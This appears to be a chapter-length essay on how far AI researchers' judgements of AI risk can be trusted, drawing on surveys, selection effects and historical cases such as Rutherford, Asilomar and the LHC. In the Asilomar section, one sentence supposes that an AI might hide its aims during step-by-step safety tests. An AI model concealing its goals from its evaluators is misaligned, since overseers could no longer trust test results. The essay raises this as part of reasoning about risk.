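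Before 2015, academics did almost no work on how to keep advanced AI safe, and the book also raises the question of whether this might mean there was no useful work to do. On Yudkowsky's approach, the answer depends on what academics gained by doing such work. If papers on the subject brought neither jobs nor grants, their absence is poor evidence that there was nothing useful to do, though it is no evidence that the problem was real either.

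Lewis's best reply to people who reason this way is to ask what makes them better than the experts. Finding a bias in a profession is no reason to prefer an amateur who may share it and knows less. He also thinks even people with a good record of defying experts are usually wrong when they do. Yudkowsky provides some support for this by admitting that he endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns that a sloppy thinker will think institutions everywhere are broken, whether or not they are.

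Yudkowsky's best reply is that nobody can defer without first deciding whom to defer to, which requires the same judgement that modest people distrust. Lewis concedes much of this and gives an example. Someone who asked in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible would have heard "no" from explosives experts and "yes" from the physicists building the atomic bomb. People who want to defer on AI must likewise choose between conference authors and safety specialists. Lewis suggests watching which way people change their minds when such groups talk to each other. Among prominent AI researchers, the best-documented changes, by Horvitz, Selman and Bengio, were towards concern, although changes in the other direction are unlikely to appear in public letters.

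Yudkowsky ends the book with *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, where he calls both modesty and immodesty bad rules of thumb because people who adopt either tend to overcorrect. On AI risk, the two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests. Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer when the experts disagree. AI researchers do disagree, so a modest person should have little confidence either that AI will be safe or that it will be catastrophic.

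### Why doubt is easier to establish than safety

Someone who cites experts to reassure the public has to show that the experts agree and that they are likely to be right. A critic only has to show that many of them disagree. That objection holds even if every expert's estimate is unreliable, because it depends only on what the experts believe.

Grace defends the AI Impacts surveys partly by arguing that if nobody who works in AI were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. The surveys show that some of them are worried, and she thinks this justifies a serious investigation, even though, as she points out, the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must on average be fairly inaccurate. That variation doesn't establish how good their combined judgement is.

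The median alone sets a limit on how reassuring the answers can be. If it is 5 percent, at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more. Even if none of them went above 5 and everyone else answered zero, the mean would be

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 percent

The real mean on the general extinction question was over six times higher. Anyone who wants to get well below 2.5 percent needs a reason to give the unworried researchers more weight than the others. Suppose a sceptic is 90 percent sure that the unworried half is right and the risk is zero. If the remaining 10 percent goes to the worried half's lowest answer, 5 percent, the estimate is still 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 percent, which is one chance in 200.

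Calling experts' estimates of AI risk worthless doesn't show that the risk is low. If we can't know that the risk is 5 percent, then for the same reasons we can't know that it is one in 10 million, the figure Ng gave the Senate forum. Sceptics can still argue from the way AI systems work, as LeCun does, and could be right, but neither they nor people who fear AI can claim that the experts have settled the matter.

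The doubt has to be widespread to defeat a consensus. If the few dissenters Miller's standard allows were enough, nobody could appeal to experts about vaccines or bridges. Those subjects also have trials and safety records, which count for much more than a poll of opinion.

### Can governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using such estimates. In their subtitle, they describe the practice as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but they reply that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of possible risks.

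Kahneman and Klein's conditions support Narayanan and Kapoor, since people who forecast extinction have neither a regular environment to learn from nor quick feedback. Grace answers that governments can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is relying on a guess that the danger is small, even if nobody states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also made such a guess when they argued that restrictive policies would probably increase the risk. A reader pointed out that this is hard to know if forecasts about AI are so unreliable.

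Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities. Analysts can also work out how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worthwhile, then ask only whether the real risk is likely to be above or below that level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is a low figure for human extinction. A testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1 percent. A median estimate of 5 percent implies a mean of at least 2.5 percent, 25 times that threshold, so the programme would be worthwhile even if researchers had exaggerated the danger twentyfold. It would not be worthwhile if their estimates were nearly a million times too high, and a change of format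 moved estimates by that much in the experiment with lightning odds.

A long pause in AI development that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth pays for itself only if that risk is above 10 percent. Respondents to the general extinction question in 2023 were almost evenly split over whether it was that high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about decisions like this one, because the answer depends on the part of the estimate that nobody can trust.

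## Do researchers judge the dangers of their own field too low or too high?

If AI researchers always underestimated the dangers of AI, or always overestimated them, the public could correct for the error. Both sides have claimed to know the direction of the error. People who fear AI say that researchers play down dangers that threaten their funding, while sceptics say that companies exaggerate dangers to sell their products. Both pressures are real, so neither side can assume that the errors all go one way.

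Money gives researchers an obvious reason to sound reassuring. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies are a major source of funding for research on the effects of their own products and also control the data. A researcher who wants to know how people use a chatbot usually has to ask its maker, whereas a climate scientist can measure the temperature without asking an oil company. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that universities now largely follow the companies' lead in generative AI, because the companies have the money and computing power and hire away academics at very high salaries. This influence doesn't always lead researchers to play down the risk of extinction. *Brainrot* complains that researchers neglect addiction and the loss of human skills, and a company could pay for research on extinction while nobody studied either of those.

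Researchers also have reasons unrelated to pay for doubting the dangers. A new law could restrict their work. People like to think their work is good for the world, which Bengio gave as one reason he had ignored the case for worry. Older AI researchers remember the funding cuts that followed exaggerated promises, so they may distrust any claim about very powerful AI, whether hopeful or frightening.

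On the other hand, people who warn of disaster get attention from reporters and governments, and a safety researcher whose field turned out to be unnecessary would need a new career. Company heads may also gain from such warnings, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement pointed out. Authors sometimes disclose these interests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that follows the disclosure rules of the policy institute RAND, acknowledges that its recommendations on overseeing AI agents could expand the market for Watertight AI, which sells such oversight. The disclosure doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it helps readers judge them, and most speakers disclose less.

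*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a non-financial cause of alarm. People tend to be hopeful about their own lives but gloomy about society's future, and they may look for reasons to justify the gloom. This probably applies more to the public than to AI researchers, most of whom expected good outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys.

Nobody has measured whether researchers feel more pressure to reassure or to raise alarm, and the same person can feel both. A claim deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it, because few people would do that for a claim they didn't believe. Hinton gave up a job and Coxon gave up shares. A safety researcher who announced that the danger was small would deserve the same credit. But a sacrifice is evidence only that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people are often wrong.

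### Who joins a field and who leaves

Even if nobody gave in to these pressures, a field's opinions would still depend on who had joined it and who had left. Suppose a company has 100 AI researchers, 20 of whom think AI is very dangerous. If half of those 20 leave over that concern and join a safety institute, the share of worried researchers at the company falls from 20 percent to 11 percent (10 of 90).

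The institute had 40 researchers, and 30 of them were worried. Five of the other ten left because they thought the work was pointless. The ten newcomers are all worried, so the institute now has 40 worried researchers out of 45, and the share has risen from 75 percent to 89 percent. The two groups disagree much more than before, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

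In this example, company researchers could accurately say that the people who build AI are calm, and the institute's staff could accurately say that the people who study the danger are alarmed. Both claims would be true in large part because people had changed jobs.

Distrust can make the separation worse. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one researcher called it "very problematic" that everyone assumes AI companies have the best scientists and so know what they are talking about. Another suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against work from universities. People who discount each other's research are less likely to notice an argument that should change their minds.

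### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Some historical cases have known outcomes. Russell's favourite is that of Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". In London, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech. While crossing a street, he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September. Russell has used the story against people who think AI could pose no risk for centuries, stressing that Szilard had his idea less than 24 hours after Rutherford's dismissal.

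Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing, firing protons at atoms. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, explains that this is a hopelessly inefficient way to get energy. But Rutherford also told the meeting, wrongly, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

The 24 hours are also less impressive than they sound, because Szilard had an idea but knew of no element that would make it work. He first suspected beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Other physicists showed little interest, and he failed to raise £2,000 to test all the elements. Chemists in Berlin did not find evidence that uranium atoms split until 1938, and the first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after the speech. That is still very fast for something an eminent expert thought would probably never happen.

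Rutherford may not have believed his own reassurance. According to the *Advent calendar #23* post, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible new weapon and discouraged interest in atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. A reader of the blog doubted that a scientist would suppress a discovery for that reason. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford recognized the danger but hid it.

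*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of a book warning about superintelligence, tells how Szilard sent the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi, who later led the 1942 experiment, answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, which he then put at 10 percent, the same as the lower end of Hinton's range for human extinction. A pollster who heard only the first answer would have recorded Fermi as certain that a chain reaction was impossible.

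### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists warned about the dangers of their own work. In the early 1970s Paul Berg was developing recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. He also knew that many of the people entering the field were biochemists, who were experts in the technique but treated viruses more like chemicals and had never learned the safety habits of microbiologists.

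In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to suspend such research until they had assessed the danger. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. The following February about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. The rules appeared in 1976 and matched the precautions to the experiment. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

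Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected, and the biologists relaxed the rules. But Berg and Pollack were right that nobody knew this in 1974, and their caution caused only a short delay. It also helped to calm the public, and none of the laws that legislators proposed passed, so the scientists kept control of their field. They may have had commercial reasons to want that control. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and business hopes in genetic engineering at the time.

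The biologists could also learn safely by starting with weakened bacteria, feeding them to animals, and loosening the rules as results came in. AI developers can also test their systems step by step, but the results would mislead them if an AI hid its aims during the tests.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists said it was safe, but they kept changing their reasons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the dispute, traces the changes:

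- In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the new collider might make one every second.
- In 2003 a panel that CERN had appointed said that any black holes would evaporate at once. The next year William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory of evaporation, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question.
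- In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that the collider would be safe even if black holes did not evaporate.

The last argument relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on Earth, "and the planet still exists". However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore examined white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop such a black hole, and found eight whose survival showed that nothing dangerous had formed in them. This improved the argument because it replaced an untested theory with stars that other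 astronomers could examine.

Ellis and colleagues wrote their review for CERN's management, and at least four of the five worked at CERN. *The Black Hole Case* shows how the conclusion grew firmer as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger". CERN's policy committee then wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger, although it had no new evidence. Few outsiders could check the calculations, and for most of those who could, disagreeing with CERN might hurt their careers.

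The physicists nevertheless seem to have been right. The chaos theorist Otto Rössler had calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions, and the collider has run at close to full energy since 2015. But some scenarios would take too long for us to have noticed them yet. Giddings and Mangano calculated that in one of them a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so the best evidence against that scenario is still the eight stars.

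### Why three cases give no base rate

Rutherford's public statement was too dismissive, Berg and Pollack feared a danger that turned out to be small, and CERN's physicists apparently judged theirs correctly. These cases can't show how often researchers judge danger correctly, because people remember them for being dramatic or instructive. Other cases would suggest a different lesson. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the reactions of one ingredient. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

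*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA had dismissed warnings from its contractor's engineers. The engineers judged the danger correctly and the managers did not, so whether "the experts" were right depends on which group one counts as experts.

Estimating how often researchers judge their own field's dangers correctly would require a list of many fields, chosen without knowing how each case turned out, and a rule for deciding who was right. Three cases would be too few, even if they were chosen at random. If researchers were right only 40 percent of the time, they would still be right in all three cases about 6 percent of the time (0.4³). The record also cannot include a field whose experts wrongly dismissed a danger that then killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write its history.

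### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues were interested in what a very low estimate of risk is worth. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the authors may have made a mistake. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

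P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first half of the sum covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is not.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is just one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

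The result is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the report's figure would therefore barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the collider. Even with that figure, the total would still be about one in a million if the chance of a flaw stayed at one in 1,000.

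The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An analysis of strange matter, another feared product of colliders, needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about three in 1,000.

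The safety case for an earlier American collider did contain errors. Its reviewers first described a risk of up to one in 5,000, on one set of assumptions, as "a comfortable margin of error", and revised their paper after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised it. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that these collisions are safe because the Earth has survived. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone discussing the risk would be living on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

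Their correction also shows the formula's limits. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and in this case the conclusion survived. The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. A critic could make almost any activity look unacceptable by choosing a high value for it. The formula can show that an extremely low estimate is overconfident, but it is poor at supplying a better one.

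Ng's estimate for AI, one in 10 million, is low enough for this to matter. Suppose a listener is 99 percent sure that his reasoning is sound, and would put the risk at 1 percent if it were not. The listener's estimate should be

0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure, even though the listener trusts him almost completely. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that catastrophe is 99 percent certain, and a listener thinks the argument has a 30 percent chance of being unsound and would put the risk at 5 percent if it were. The listener's estimate should then be 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 71 percent.

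A second argument can reduce the problem if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case in layers for this reason. LeCun also has more than one argument about AI, but his doubts about language models mostly concern how soon dangerous AI could arrive. Once it does, his case rests on engineers building safe goals into it.

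*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* explains why good scientists may be badly prepared to judge catastrophic risks. In ordinary research, they sensibly ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right because they have better uses for their time. When the question is whether an experiment could destroy the world, a 1 percent chance of error is enormous, so someone should be assigned to look for flaws. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, adds that an acceptable level of risk should be agreed well in advance, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should be involved. Such experts are hard to find in AI, since most people who understand the systems well either build them or work on making them safe.

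### Five checks

These cases suggest five questions to ask when researchers describe the dangers of their own field:

1. What exactly did they answer or assert? Fermi's "Nuts!" meant 10 percent.
2. Whom does the claim count, and whom does it leave out? NASA's managers and the contractor's engineers gave opposite answers.
3. What reasons do they give, and can outsiders examine them? Astronomers could check the eight white dwarfs.
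4. What do they gain or lose by saying it? Berg held up his own experiments.
5. What would change their minds? The biologists' rules included a way to amend them as evidence came in.

The 2009 AAAI report does badly on most of them. The chairs wrote of the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, which could have meant one in a million or Fermi's 10 percent. They spoke only for the panelists and gave outsiders almost no reasons to examine. According to Horvitz and Selman, the panelists shared "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI's influence and wanted outsiders to hear more about its promise. The panelists had something to lose if the public became afraid of AI, though this doesn't show that they were mistaken. The chairs did not say what would change their minds, although Selman later reported that faster progress had changed the mood among AI researchers.

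The 2026 staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, does somewhat better. It contains a precise request, for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary, but its "real risk" is as vague as the panel's "low likelihood". The signatories chose themselves, but they gave reasons, and 76 added personal comments. Dawn Song of Meta, for example, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Outsiders can examine such tests, but they can't easily check the statement's main premise, that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

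The signatories' interests could favor either understating or overstating the danger. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, while talk of dangerously powerful AI could raise it, and rules on pacing might protect the companies already ahead. They didn't specify what would change their minds either, but their main worry can be tested. If companies automate most of their research and progress barely accelerates, the case for tools to slow it down will be much weaker.
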